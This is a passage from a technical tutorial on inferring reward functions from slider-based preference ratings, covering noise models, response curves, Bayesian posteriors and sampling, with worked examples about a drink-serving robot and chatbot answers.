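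The theorem is fairly weak. It allows the two errors to be equal, and it concerns the worst remaining candidate, whereas the robot would normally pick a more central one. More importantly, it holds only without noise. Earlier, the customer answered one query three times and marked 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. If those marks were exact, the same gap would have to equal 0.3β, 0.4β and 0.8β, so the feasible set would be empty. Noise can also push a mark to the wrong side of zero, and then the slider's feasible set no longer lies inside the feasible set from a correct choice.

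The proof fails even if the only error is rounding. If ψ is 0.04 and the slider records steps of 0.1, it records the customer's mark as 0. A recorded 0 is consistent with any gap from -0.05β to 0.05β, including negative gaps that a correct strict choice would have ruled out.

### The probability of each recorded position

Real annotators miss the noiseless position because they may care about features the robot doesn't measure, combine the features nonlinearly, or be unsure. Wilde and colleagues represent all of this with a single error, e, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The slider then records the multiple of the step size ε closest to ψ + e, or the nearest end of the slider if ψ + e lies beyond it.

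The slider records a position μ between the ends when ψ + e falls within half a step of it. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, as before, the probabilities are:

- for μ between the ends, Φ((μ + ε/2 - ψ)/σ) - Φ((μ - ε/2 - ψ)/σ);
- for μ = 1, 1 - Φ((1 - ε/2 - ψ)/σ);
- for μ = -1, Φ((-1 + ε/2 - ψ)/σ).

The ends of the slider have their own formulas because each end collects all the values that would fall beyond it. The table applies these formulas to the example with Δ = 0.6, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, so that ψ = 0.3. It uses two noise scales from the paper by Wilde and colleagues, who set σ to 0.1 in their main simulations and to 0.35 when they learned from real people.

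| Recorded rating | σ = 0.35 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| -1 to -0.1 | 15.9% | 0.02% |
| 0 | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 or 0.2 | 20.6% | 30.2% |
| 0.3 | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| 0.4 or 0.5 | 20.6% | 30.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 20.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 3.2% | Almost 0 |

The customer's true answer under the model is 0.3. With a noise scale of σ = 0.35, her mark lands on the wrong side of zero 16 per cent of the time and exactly on zero another 8 per cent. She is also more likely to mark 0.6 or above than to mark 0.3. With σ = 0.1, her mark lands on the wrong side about once in 4,300 answers.

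Oddly, the model predicts that even an extremely strong preference won't reliably put a customer's mark at the end of the slider. The error is added after the curve has levelled off, so any negative error moves her mark back from the end, even when an enormous reward gap gives ψ = 1. At σ = 0.35 and ε = 0.1, the slider would record a 1 only 56 per cent of the time, however large the gap. Other noise models avoid this problem.

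### Soft choice as a three-position slider

If ε is 1, the slider can record only -1, 0 and 1, which correspond to the soft-choice answers "second", "about equal" and "first". Without noise, the customer answers "about equal" whenever the gap is smaller than β/2 in either direction. In the example, with ψ = 0.3 and σ = 0.35, she answers "first" 28 per cent of the time, "about equal" 71 per cent and "second" 1 per cent. Wilde and colleagues used this version as the baseline in their simulations, so that the slider and the soft choice would share the same assumptions about the annotator.

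Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, had modelled soft choice differently, by adding a minimum perceivable difference, d, to the Bradley-Terry model. The annotator chooses the first option with probability logistic(Δ - d), the second with probability logistic(-Δ - d), and otherwise answers "about equal". When d is 0, the probability of "about equal" is zero and the model reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry. With d = 1, the value used in their simulations, and Δ = 0.6, the probabilities are 40 per cent for "first", 43 per cent for "about equal" and 17 per cent for "second".

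The two models therefore allow the same answers but can predict very different shares for each. As the gap grows, the probability of "about equal" approaches zero in the 2019 model, but it never falls below 7.7 per cent in the three-position slider model with σ = 0.35.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the robot wants to know whether ψ is 0.7 or 0.9. With three positions, the customer answers "first" at least 97 per cent of the time in either case, so the robot learns almost nothing from the answer. With steps of 0.1, a mark of 0.7 favours 0.7 over 0.9 by about 6 to 1. With three positions, the robot can distinguish 0.3 from 0.7 much more easily, because the boundary between "about equal" and "first" lies halfway between them.

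### Comparing two sets of weights

The robot uses the position probabilities to compare candidate weights after each mark. For example, β is still 2 and the customer marks 0.6 on the query with g = (1, 1, 1). Weights of (1.5, -0.4, -0.5) imply a gap of 0.6 and a rating of 0.3. Weights of (2.0, -0.3, -0.3), which give more importance to juice and less to the route, imply a gap of 1.4 and a rating of 0.7.

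| | σ = 0.35 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.6 if ψ = 0.3 | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Probability of 0.6 if ψ = 0.7 | 10.9% | 24.2% |
| Odds in favour of the second weights | 1.4 to 1 | 40 to 1 |

If the robot considered the two sets equally likely beforehand, it now gives the second set a probability of 58 per cent at the larger noise scale and 98 per cent at the smaller one. The same mark can therefore be weak or nearly conclusive evidence, depending on the noise scale the analyst sets.

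For a continuous slider, away from the ends, the odds are exp([(μ - ψ₁)² - (μ - ψ₂)²]/(2σ²)), where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the two predictions. The log odds are proportional to 1/σ², so reducing σ from 0.35 to 0.1 multiplies them by 12.25. The formula gives odds of 1.4 to 1 at σ = 0.35 and 55 to 1 at σ = 0.1. Rounding has almost no effect at σ = 0.35, where a step is small compared with the noise, but it noticeably weakens the evidence at σ = 0.1.

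Wilde and colleagues chose σ using a small pilot study. Three people each answered 30 random queries, 20 with the slider and 10 as soft choices. For each σ from 0.05 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05, they fitted the model to ten slider answers and the ten soft choices, then measured how well it predicted the other ten slider answers. A σ of 0.35 predicted best, and they used it for everyone in the main studies.

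A value that high means a typical error covers more than a sixth of the slider's full length. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the model may be inaccurate. If the true response curve bends, or if people care about a feature the robot ignores, a linear model with the robot's features can only account for the mismatch by raising σ. The estimate therefore includes both the customer's inconsistency and the analyst's mistakes. The high σ also means that each simulated rating in the main experiments carried far more information than a rating from a person.

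### The joint posterior

With many queries and unknown α, the robot applies Bayes' rule to the weights and α together. If the errors are independent from one query to the next,

posterior(w, α) ∝ prior(w) × prior(α) × P(μ₁ | w, α) × P(μ₂ | w, α) × … × P(μₖ | w, α).

Each candidate pair of w and α determines δ, then β, then the noiseless rating for every query, so each factor is one of the position probabilities above. Wilde and colleagues write the update as an integral over the unknown ψ, but this direct form is easier to compute. They use the posterior mean as the learned weights.

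When there are few unknowns, the robot can evaluate the posterior on a grid. Suppose that a trajectory serves juice or water and spends from 0 to 5 seconds over the stove, and that nothing else affects its reward. Let juice add 1 to the reward and each second over the stove subtract c. The best trajectory has a reward of 1 and the worst has -5c, so δ = 1 + 5c. Consider three values of c and two of α, all equally likely at first.

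The customer answers two queries. In the first, the routes are the same, and she marks 0.5 for juice over water, a gap of 1. In the second, the drinks are the same, and she marks 0.6 for avoiding two seconds over the stove, a gap of 2c. With ε = 0.1, the six combinations compare as follows.

| c | α | β | Predicted ratings | Posterior, σ = 0.35 | Posterior, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 and 0.40 | 8% | Below 0.1% |
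| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 and 0.20 | 14% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 and 0.53 | 23% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 and 0.27 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 and 0.60 | 26% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 and 0.30 | 14% | 0.1% |

The first mark cannot distinguish a customer with c = 0.2 and α = 1 from one with c = 0.6 and α = 0.5, because β is 2 for both and both should mark 0.5, but the second mark can. To estimate c, the robot adds the probabilities of all rows with the same c, regardless of α. At σ = 0.35, the probabilities that c is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are 22, 38 and 40 per cent, with a mean of 0.44. At σ = 0.1, the mean is 0.56.

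This difference can change what the robot does. If it can fetch juice only by spending two seconds over the stove, the expected net reward is 1 - 2 × 0.44 = 0.12 at the larger noise scale, so it should fetch the juice. At the smaller scale the expected net reward is -0.12, so it should bring water.

Fixing α in advance matters just as much. If the analyst assumes α = 1 and σ = 0.1, only three rows remain. The most probable cost is then 0.4, at 53 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for 0.6. The mean falls to 0.42, and the robot now goes over the stove. But none of the three rows fits the two marks well, and Bayes' rule only ranks the candidates the analyst supplies. The analyst should therefore compare the predicted ratings with the recorded ones before trusting the posterior.

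### Sampling when the grid is too large

The robot in the user studies had eight features. A grid with 20 values for each weight and 20 for α would have 20⁹ points, or 512 billion. Wilde and colleagues' paper does not name a method for computing the posterior, but the Bıyık and colleagues study of choice queries had used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which works here too. It moves through the possible values at random and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For the slider model, the steps are:

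1. Start from any weight vector of length at most 1 and any allowed α. With these, compute δ, β, the noiseless ratings and the posterior, leaving out its unknown constant.
2. Propose a small random change to w and α, drawn so that the reverse change is equally likely. If the proposal falls outside the allowed range, reject it.
3. Recompute everything for the proposal, including δ, which changes with w.
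4. Accept the proposal if its posterior is higher. If it is lower, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one.
5. Record the current position, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 2.
6. After many repetitions, discard the early positions, which still depend on the starting point. Scale the remaining weight vectors to length 1 and average them.

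Bıyık used a uniform prior over weight vectors of length at most 1 for choice experiments. With the slider, the length doesn't affect the ratings, so this prior is effectively uniform over directions. The scaling in the last step prevents longer vectors from counting more in the average.

The robot can use the same samples to choose its next query. For each possible pair of videos, it computes the probability of every slider position under every sample. Wilde and colleagues' information-gain rule favours pairs for which different samples predict different slider positions, each with little uncertainty. In the grid example, after the first mark, a query about stove time would produce clearly different predictions, since the two tied combinations predict 0.2 and 0.6. Another query about juice with identical routes would not separate them.

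Bıyık notes that Bayesian learning of this kind becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, which rules out most neural networks. One can still train a network by gradient descent to maximize the probability of the recorded ratings, but this gives a single estimate of the reward and no measure of its uncertainty.

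## Choosing the curve from reward gap to rating

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers, A, B and C, and an annotator's latent rewards for them are 3, 1 and 0. Her response curve is ψ = tanh(Δ/2), where Δ is the reward gap. The curve is steep around zero and flattens as it approaches -1 and 1. She makes no errors. The analyst asks her to compare A and B each with C, the worst answer. She marks 0.91 for A and 0.46 for B.

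The analyst assumes a straight line, as Wilde and colleagues do. With C's reward set to zero and the saturation point as the unit, the marks give a reward of 0.905 for A and 0.46 for B. The chatbot then has to choose between giving B for certain and trying a harder approach that produces A half the time and C the other half. By these figures, the gamble is worth 0.45, so B looks marginally better. The true values are 1.5 for the gamble and 1 for B. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the two marks alone, because a straight line fits any two marks exactly when the analyst is free to choose both rewards.

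### Four candidate curves

A response curve should rise with the reward gap, and swapping the two options should reverse the sign of the mark. *When Less Is More* (2025) calls any function with these two properties a "strength link function". The table shows four candidates for positive gaps, where λ sets the scale of the tanh curve and m is the exponent of the power law.

| Curve | Noiseless rating | Slope near zero | At the end of the slider |
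|---|---|---|---|
| Line that levels off | Δ/β up to β, then 1 | 1/β | Reaches 1 at β and stays there |
| tanh | tanh(Δ/λ) | 1/λ | Approaches 1 but never reaches it |
| Power law | (Δ/β)ᵐ up to β, then 1 | Infinite if m < 1, zero if m > 1 | Reaches 1 at β and stays there |
| Learned from data | Increasing heights at a few chosen gaps, joined smoothly | Whatever the data imply | Unknown beyond the largest gap in the data |

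The logistic curve is a shifted and rescaled tanh curve, since tanh(Δ/2) = 2 · logistic(Δ) - 1, so it is not a fifth candidate. The log-odds formula from the probability reading therefore also correctly converts the mark of an annotator who reports strength on a tanh curve with λ = 2. An analyst can use the formula without treating the mark as a vote share.

| Reward gap | Line, β = 2 | tanh(Δ/2) | Power law, m = 0.5, β = 4 | Power law, m = 1.5, β = 4 |
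|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

The square-root curve (m = 0.5) stays close to tanh for gaps between 1 and 3, but gives three times tanh's rating at a gap of 0.1. An annotator with that curve would rarely leave the slider near the middle, whereas one with m = 1.5 would leave it there for every small difference.

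*When Less Is More* also gives a formula for more curves, φ(x) = C · log(F(x)/(1 - F(x))), where F is the cumulative distribution of any symmetric continuous random variable. The logistic distribution gives a straight line. The normal distribution gives a curve that bends upwards, whose value at a gap of 2 is 2.25 times its value at a gap of 1. These functions have no upper limit, so the analyst would have to cut them off or compress them to fit a slider's range.

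Where a curve is nearly flat, small errors in the mark cause large errors in the inferred gap, as with the log-odds of near-unanimous votes. On tanh(Δ/2), an error of 0.05 in the mark at a true gap of 3 gives an inferred gap of 2.5 or 3.8. For choices, *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) describes this difficulty with a constant κ, assuming that the slope of the link function is at least 1/κ over the whole range of gaps. For tanh(Δ/2), κ is 2 near zero but must be 11 to cover gaps up to 3. On the levelled line, the slope is zero beyond β, so no finite κ satisfies this assumption there.

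### The additivity test

On a straight line below the saturation point, the ratings of three options must add up:

(r_A - r_B)/β + (r_B - r_C)/β = (r_A - r_C)/β.

The analyst can check this by asking the annotator for the missing comparison, A against B, which she marks 0.76. If the straight line is right, this mark and her 0.46 for B against C should add up to her mark for A against C. They add up to 1.22, but she marked only 0.91, so the straight line is wrong if her marks are exact.

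Suppose the analyst fits a straight line to all three marks anyway, choosing the rewards that minimise the sum of squared errors. With C at zero, the solution is

- B = (2 × 0.462 + 0.905 - 0.762)/3 = 0.36,
- A = (2 × 0.905 + 0.462 + 0.762)/3 = 1.01.

The gamble is now worth 0.51 and B only 0.36, so the chatbot makes the right decision despite the wrong curve. The fit is still visibly poor. Each prediction is off by 0.11, and the usual estimate of the noise scale from these errors is 0.18, even though the annotator made no errors.

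The same test works for other curves. The analyst uses the curve under test to convert each mark into a gap, then checks whether the gaps add up. With tanh(Δ/2) they do, since 2 + 1 = 3. With the square-root curve, the gaps are proportional to the squares of the marks, and 0.58 + 0.21 = 0.79, against 0.82 for the direct comparison. This means the annotator should have marked 0.89 instead of 0.91, a difference too small to register on a slider with steps of 0.1. Three marks are therefore enough to reject the line here, but not to determine which curve should replace it.

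The choice still matters a little. The last column below gives the chance of getting A that makes the gamble as good as B.

| How the analyst reads the marks | Reward of B | Reward of A | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, two marks | 0.46 | 0.91 | 51% |
| Line, three marks | 0.36 | 1.01 | 35% |
| Square root, three marks | 0.22 | 0.81 | 27% |
| tanh(Δ/2), which is correct | 1 | 3 | 33% |

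If the line levels off, a sum of 1.22 implies a mark of 1 for A against C, but noise with a scale of σ = 0.1 could easily lower that mark to 0.91. A triad with a sum below 1 gives a better test. Suppose a fourth answer, D, has a reward of 2. The annotator marks 0.46 for D against B, 0.46 for B against C and 0.76 for D against C, so the sum exceeds the direct mark by 0.16. The random error in that difference has a standard deviation of √3·σ. The analyst needs about 5 such triads at σ = 0.1, and 56 at σ = 0.35, for the discrepancy to reach two standard errors.

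The end of the slider can also make a straight curve look bent, because it cuts off upward errors and leaves downward ones. At σ = 0.35, an annotator with a perfectly straight curve and a noiseless rating of 0.92 would average only 0.82, while her two smaller marks would still add up to 0.91 on average. Keeping the marks well away from the ends avoids this, but tanh is nearly straight there, so the test has little to detect. The alternative is to compare the likelihoods of the curves, using the probabilities of the recorded positions, which already allow for the cut-off.

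### How people report differences

Psychologists have measured response curves directly, though for sensations rather than preferences. In 1968, Curtis, Attneave and Harrington had ten students lift pairs of weights between 10 and 310 grams and give a number for how different the two weights felt (*A test of a two-stage model of magnitude judgment*). The students could use any positive number, a method known as magnitude estimation.

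The model has two stages. Felt heaviness grows as the physical weight to the power k, and the reported number grows as the felt difference to the power m. The second stage serves as the response curve. In the pooled data, k was 0.645 and m was 1.14. The fitted model predicts that the 34 grams between weights of 10 and 44 grams feel like a bigger difference than the 46 grams between 70 and 116 grams, and that students report about 20 for the first pair and 17 for the second. The pooled response curve bends only slightly, but individual values of m ranged from 0.71 to 1.92, so doubling the felt difference multiplied one student's number by 1.6 and another's by 3.8. The students also judged single weights, which gave a second estimate of m for each person. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.96, so the variation was probably not just noise.

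The two stages matter for robots too. If the customer's dislike of the stove levels off after a few seconds, her marks will flatten even if her response curve is straight. An analyst can separate the two effects by comparing her marks for 0 versus 2 seconds with her marks for 4 versus 6 seconds, keeping everything else the same. If reward is linear in seconds, the two reward gaps are equal, and any response curve predicts equal marks.

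*Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1980) cites ten later experiments of this kind, in which m ranged from 1.1 to 2.1 and averaged 1.47. People who choose their own numbers thus tend to exaggerate large differences. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators also named open-ended dollar amounts, so their answers may have the same bias. Birnbaum reports that the curve is usually nearly straight when people instead rate differences on a fixed scale.

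The wording of the question may also change the curve. Birnbaum reanalysed nine experiments in which people judged both "ratios" and "differences" of the same stimuli. The results suggest that people subtract in both cases, and that their "ratio" answers grow roughly exponentially with the difference. Asking raters how many times better one answer is could therefore produce a much more sharply bent curve than asking how much better it is.

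In difference scaling, an observer gives no numbers, but sees two pairs of stimuli and says which pair differs more. Knoblauch and Maloney implement this method as software in *MLDS*. The standard analysis assumes additivity. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022) drop that assumption and learn an increasing curve f from the true difference to the perceived one. They join a few points with smooth cubic pieces that never decrease.

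An increasing f preserves which of two differences is larger, so the evidence about its shape comes from people's mistakes. If f is a square root, differences of 1 and 2 seem 0.41 apart, while differences of 9 and 10 seem only 0.16 apart. Observers should then make more mistakes comparing 9 with 10 than comparing 1 with 2, although both pairs are truly 1 apart. Teti and colleagues call this pattern diminishing returns. They test for it by regressing accuracy on the average size of the two differences, controlling for the gap between them.

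They applied the method to three existing datasets:

- For the lightness of grey patches, they found strong diminishing returns in some viewing conditions. Adding the curve raised the accuracy of predictions by about 19 percentage points, to slightly above 70 per cent, although the model without it had done little better than chance.
- For the slant of a textured surface, accuracy fell from 93 to 64 per cent when they added the curve, which they take as evidence for additivity. A flexible curve can always become a straight line, so a fall of that size suggests a fitting problem. Better evidence is that the simpler model's errors did not depend on the average size of the differences.
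- For an illusion in which a coloured outline tints the white area inside it, accuracy fell from 86 to 76 per cent, but the simpler model's errors did vary with the size of the differences. They call the evidence against additivity weak.

*Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025) reports diminishing returns on two further colour scales, from green to pink and from blue to orange.

None of this determines the right curve for preferences between chatbot answers or robot trajectories. A curve such as tanh, which is nearly straight in the middle and bends towards the ends, seems a reasonable first guess because a slider is more like a fixed rating scale than open-ended numbers. With plenty of ratings, an analyst could instead learn the curve, preferably with few parameters. In simulations by Teti and colleagues, curves with four parameters came closer to the true curve than those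 with eight or twelve. Better predictions of people's answers indicated a more accurate curve, but a better likelihood did not. When a scale has only a few labelled levels, learned thresholds serve a similar purpose.

### What the marks can determine

If the analyst knows the curve and it keeps rising, every noiseless mark gives an exact reward gap. Assmus and colleagues invert the logistic function in the same way for vote shares, and note that other link functions could replace it. If the analyst knows that the curve is tanh(Δ/λ) but not the value of λ, the three marks in the example imply gaps of λ/2, λ and 3λ/2. The first two sum to the third for any λ, so the marks determine the gaps only up to a common factor.

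Some comparisons can be settled even when the curve is unknown. The annotator marked 0.76 for A against B and 0.46 for B against C. On any increasing curve, the first reward gap must be larger, so B lies less than halfway from C to A. The even gamble between A and C therefore has a higher expected reward than B. If the chance of A is only 40 per cent, the ratings don't determine which is better, because B could lie anywhere between C and the halfway point.

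Answer D removes this ambiguity. The annotator marks 0.46 for B against C, for D against B and for A against D. Equal marks mean equal gaps, so B and D divide the distance from C to A into thirds. If the analyst sets that distance to 3, the rewards for C, B, D and A are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The other marks then give two more points on the curve, 0.76 for a gap of 2 and 0.91 for a gap of 3.

Difference measurement theory, which uses rankings of pairs by the size of their difference, generalises this argument. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states the condition formally: the pair (a, b) ranks above (c, d) exactly when |v(a) - v(b)| is greater than |v(c) - v(d)|, where v is the latent value. With enough suitably spaced options, such rankings determine v up to a shift and a change of scale. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites this result to explain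 why a ranking of comparisons is such a strong signal. Real marks contain noise and rounding, so an analyst can find only approximately equal steps.

The theory can also be tested without choosing a curve. The test compares two triads, i, j, k and i′, j′, k′, each in order of increasing reward. If the gap from i to j is smaller than that from i′ to j′, and the gap from j to k is smaller than that from j′ to k′, then the gap from i to k must be smaller than that from i′ to k′. Teti and colleagues take this condition, the six-point property, from the measurement theorists Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. They show that it holds for any increasing curve, so it cannot be used to tell whether the curve is straight. If marks violate it by more than noise would explain, the analyst should drop the assumption that a mark depends only on the difference between two fixed rewards.

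Ratings may depend on more than the reward gap Δ. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes that choices depend on the gap divided by the total size of the advantages and disadvantages. In the first drink query, juice contributed 1.5, the stove -1.2 and the shorter distance 0.5. The gap is 0.8 and the total size is 3.2, so the ratio is 0.25. Saving two seconds over the stove, with nothing else changed, also gives a gap of 0.8, but the ratio is 1, so the customer should choose far more consistently. The paper proves that choice probabilities of this form determine both the feature weights, up to scale, and the curve from ratio to probability. If slider marks work the same way, no function of Δ alone can fit them.

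For large datasets, Kaufmann and colleagues sort comparisons by a strength signal within each group, such as all those from one annotator, and train a neural network to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. The signal only has to rise with preference strength within each group. In simulations that used response times as the signal, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. It still assumes a probability model for errors in the ranking, and that model influences the sizes of the learned gaps.

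### When the wrong curve does harm

If the chatbot only has to pick the best of several answers, and the annotator has compared each with the same reference answer, any increasing curve gives the same winner. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains that a utility function and any increasing transformation of it represent the same preferences. Some training methods use this fact. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) estimates only which of two policies has the higher value, without knowing the link function, and uses that to update the policy. The paper proves that the method converges and reports that it handled link function mismatch in simulated robot tasks.

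Without the common reference, a straight line can give the wrong ranking. Suppose the annotator has compared A with C, B with C and D with B, but never A with D. A straight line gives D a reward of 0.46 + 0.46 = 0.92 and A a reward of 0.91. The analyst would rank D above A, although D's true reward is 2 and A's is 3. This happens because the curve flattens as the reward gap grows, so the ratings for two small gaps can add up to more than the rating for one larger gap.

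The same arithmetic distorts trade-offs between features. If the annotator values one improvement at 3 and two others at 1 each, and rates each separately against the unimproved answer, the straight line makes the two small improvements together look better than the large one. A developer with time for only the large improvement or the two small ones would choose the small ones, although the annotator values them less.

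The sizes of the reward gaps affect optimisation even when every answer is in the right order. Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Under a common form of this penalty, with a weight of 1, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If A, B and C start out equally likely, the true rewards give them shares of 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The straight-line rewards from the first two marks, stretched so that A again has a reward of 3, put B at 1.53 and give shares of 78, 18 and 4 per cent. Adjusting the weight of the penalty would not correct this, because it scales all the gaps equally and leaves B just over halfway between C and A.

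## Choosing the noise model

Even with the right response curve, marks scatter around the noiseless rating ψ. Most examples so far have used normal errors, rounded to the nearest slider position. Real ratings often look different from what this assumption implies, which is that repeated marks away from the ends of the slider form a single symmetrical hump and very large misses almost never happen.

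### Piles, round numbers and slips

The most detailed measurements of rounding come from ratings of health, mood and opinion, so they are only a rough guide to preference sliders. Shmueli (2005), in *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, analysed about 4,500 answers from Israelis aged 45 to 75 who rated their own health from -100 to 100. Multiples of 10 made up 89 per cent of the answers, other multiples of 5 made up 9 per cent, and everything else 2 per cent. Exactly 50 accounted for 98 per cent of the answers between 41 and 50, and exactly 100 for 76 per cent of those between 91 and 100. People gave their numbers aloud, which probably encouraged round ones.

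Ten points on that scale correspond to 0.1 on a slider from -1 to 1, so a step size of ε = 0.1 already allows for most of this rounding. If a slider shows its numbers and records steps of 0.01, a mark of exactly 0.50 may mean anything from about 0.45 to 0.55.

Marks also cluster at the ends of the scale, as the percentage ratings in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* did at both 0 and 100. Other people are reluctant to mark positions near the endpoints, which *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* calls end aversion.

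A pile of ratings at zero is harder to interpret. In *Inflated Discrete Beta Regression Models for Likert and Discrete Rating Scale Outcomes*, Taverne and Lambert (2014) suspect that such piles mix people who would always choose that level with people who might equally have chosen a neighbouring one. If the ratings come from a slider whose handle starts in the middle, a zero may also come from an annotator who never touched it, a problem Angelike and Reips (2026) note in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*.

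Some marks are careless. Vollbracht, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Slider versus Likert scales*, asked people about their mood four times a day for three weeks, and reversed some of the questions. They discarded 363 of 22,093 sets of answers, or 1.6 per cent, as inconsistent. This figure combines sliders with five-point scales, and it probably understates carelessness, since careless answers can be consistent by chance.

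Angelike and Reips measured how accurately people can place a mark when they know where it should go. Online, 222 people each placed 13 percentages on a line twice. They missed by an average of 3.66 points out of 100 with a draggable slider and 2.72 points when they clicked on the line. On a slider from -1 to 1, these are 0.07 and 0.05. A normal error with an average size of 0.07 has a standard deviation of about 0.09, which would account for only 7 per cent of the noise variance if σ = 0.35. If that noise scale is roughly right, most of the error comes from the annotator's judgement or from the analyst's model.

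### Whether the noise comes first

The 2021 model of Wilde and colleagues levels off the rating and then adds the error. One could also add the error to the reward gap and then level off the result. If clip(x) means x cut off at -1 and 1, the two versions are

- levelling first: μ = clip(Δ/β) + e,
- noise first: μ = clip(Δ/β + e),

with the slider recording the nearest available position in both cases. In the first version, the annotator judges the gap correctly but misses the position she wants. In the second, she misjudges the gap but marks her judgement accurately. Statisticians call the second version a censored normal model, or a two-limit Tobit.

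The table compares the two at σ = 0.35 and ε = 0.1.

| Reward gap | Chance of a 1, levelling first | Chance of a 1, noise first | Chance of a 0.8, levelling first | Chance of a 0.8, noise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8β | 33% | 33% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| β | 56% | 56% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 1.5β | 56% | 94% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| 2β | 56% | 99.9% | 9.7% | 0.03% |

The versions agree exactly for gaps up to β. Beyond that, ψ stays at 1, so the levelling-first probabilities stop changing. The average mark never rises above 0.86, however much better the first option is.

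Suppose the customer marks 0.8. With levelling first, this mark is only 1.2 times as likely under a gap of 0.8β as under a gap of 2β or 20β, so it does almost nothing to rule out large gaps. With noise first, it is about 340 times as likely under a gap of 0.8β as under a gap of 2β, and if all gaps were equally likely beforehand, the true gap is probably between 0.1β and 1.5β.

The order of noise and levelling also affects what we can learn from marks at the end of the scale. If noise comes first, a mark of 1 is 1.8 times as likely under a gap of 2β as under a gap of β, so five such marks are about 19 times as likely. If levelling comes first, no number of end marks can distinguish the two gaps.

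Adding the noise before the levelling-off seems the better default. Placement error is small, and an annotator who wants the end of the slider can drag the handle until it stops. Features that the robot ignores also change the reward gap itself, so their effect comes before the levelling-off. The main exception is an annotator with end aversion, who rarely marks 1 however strong her preference. The levelling-first model may fit her marks better, but it would treat her aversion as placement error.

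An analyst can test whether levelling or noise comes first by repeating a comparison with a very large gap, such as one between a robot that delivers the drink and one that drops the glass. At a gap of 2β, the probability of five marks of 1 in a row is 5 per cent if levelling comes first and 99 per cent if noise comes first.

### Likelihoods for a bounded scale

For the censored normal model on a continuous slider, let t = Δ/β. The likelihood of a mark is

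- the normal density with mean t and standard deviation σ, for μ between the ends;
- Φ((t - 1)/σ), for μ = 1;
- Φ((-1 - t)/σ), for μ = -1.

For a slider with steps, the formulas for the 2021 model still apply, with t in place of ψ.

This model suits data in which one process produces all the marks, including those at the ends. *Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses* (Kosmidis and Zeileis, 2024) gives the example of a reading test on which 13 of 44 children had perfect scores. A perfect score means that a child's ability was at least high enough to complete every task. Similarly, a mark of 1 means that the first option is better by at least β, allowing for error.

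The beta distribution offers more flexible shapes. It describes numbers between 0 and 1, so the analyst first converts the mark μ to y = (1 + μ)/2. If y has mean m and precision φ, its variance is m(1 - m)/(1 + φ), so the noise shrinks towards the ends of the slider. For example, if the standard deviation of μ is 0.35 at the middle, it is 0.21 at an average rating of 0.8. The usual choice m = logistic(kΔ), where k is a positive constant, also fixes the response curve, because it makes the average rating tanh(kΔ/2).

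A plain beta distribution can't handle marks at the ends of the scale, where its density is usually zero or infinite. A common remedy is to squeeze all the marks slightly inwards by replacing y with (y + u)/(1 + 2u) for some small u. Kosmidis and Zeileis show that the choice of u can change the conclusions. In the reading data, the evidence that the effect of IQ depends on dyslexia ranged from weak to strong as they varied u. The choice also affects rewards. If the analyst converts marks to reward gaps by taking log-odds, an end mark implies a gap of 4.6 with u = 0.01 and 6.9 with u = 0.001.

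A better remedy is to give the ends their own probability. In the zero-one-inflated beta model, the annotator marks one of the ends with probability a, and if she does, she picks the upper end with probability c. The likelihood is then ac for a mark of 1, a(1 - c) for a mark of -1, and (1 - a) times the beta density for anything in between. This fits when people first decide whether the case is clear-cut and, if it isn't, then think about where to put the slider. *Thinking Inside the Bounds* warns that the model may work poorly when few marks lie at the ends.

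To learn a reward from this model, the analyst must make a and c depend on the reward gap. Otherwise the end marks, which reflect the strongest preferences, have no influence on the learned reward. Ordered beta regression, which *Threat expectancies in a VR fear conditioning paradigm follow non-linear extinction patterns* applies to ratings of expected threat, provides a simple way to do this. For a preference slider, one could set

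- P(μ = 1) = logistic(kΔ - h),
- P(μ = -1) = logistic(-kΔ - h),

and use a beta distribution with mean logistic(kΔ) for the remaining marks. A larger h makes end marks rarer. With k = 1 and h = 3, a gap of 1 produces a mark of 1 about 12 per cent of the time, and a gap of 5 does so 88 per cent of the time.

Kosmidis and Zeileis instead model all ratings with a single process. They stretch the beta distribution a distance u beyond each end of the scale and treat any value past an end as a rating at that end. With u = 0 this is the plain beta model, and as u grows it approaches the censored normal, so the data can help choose between the two.

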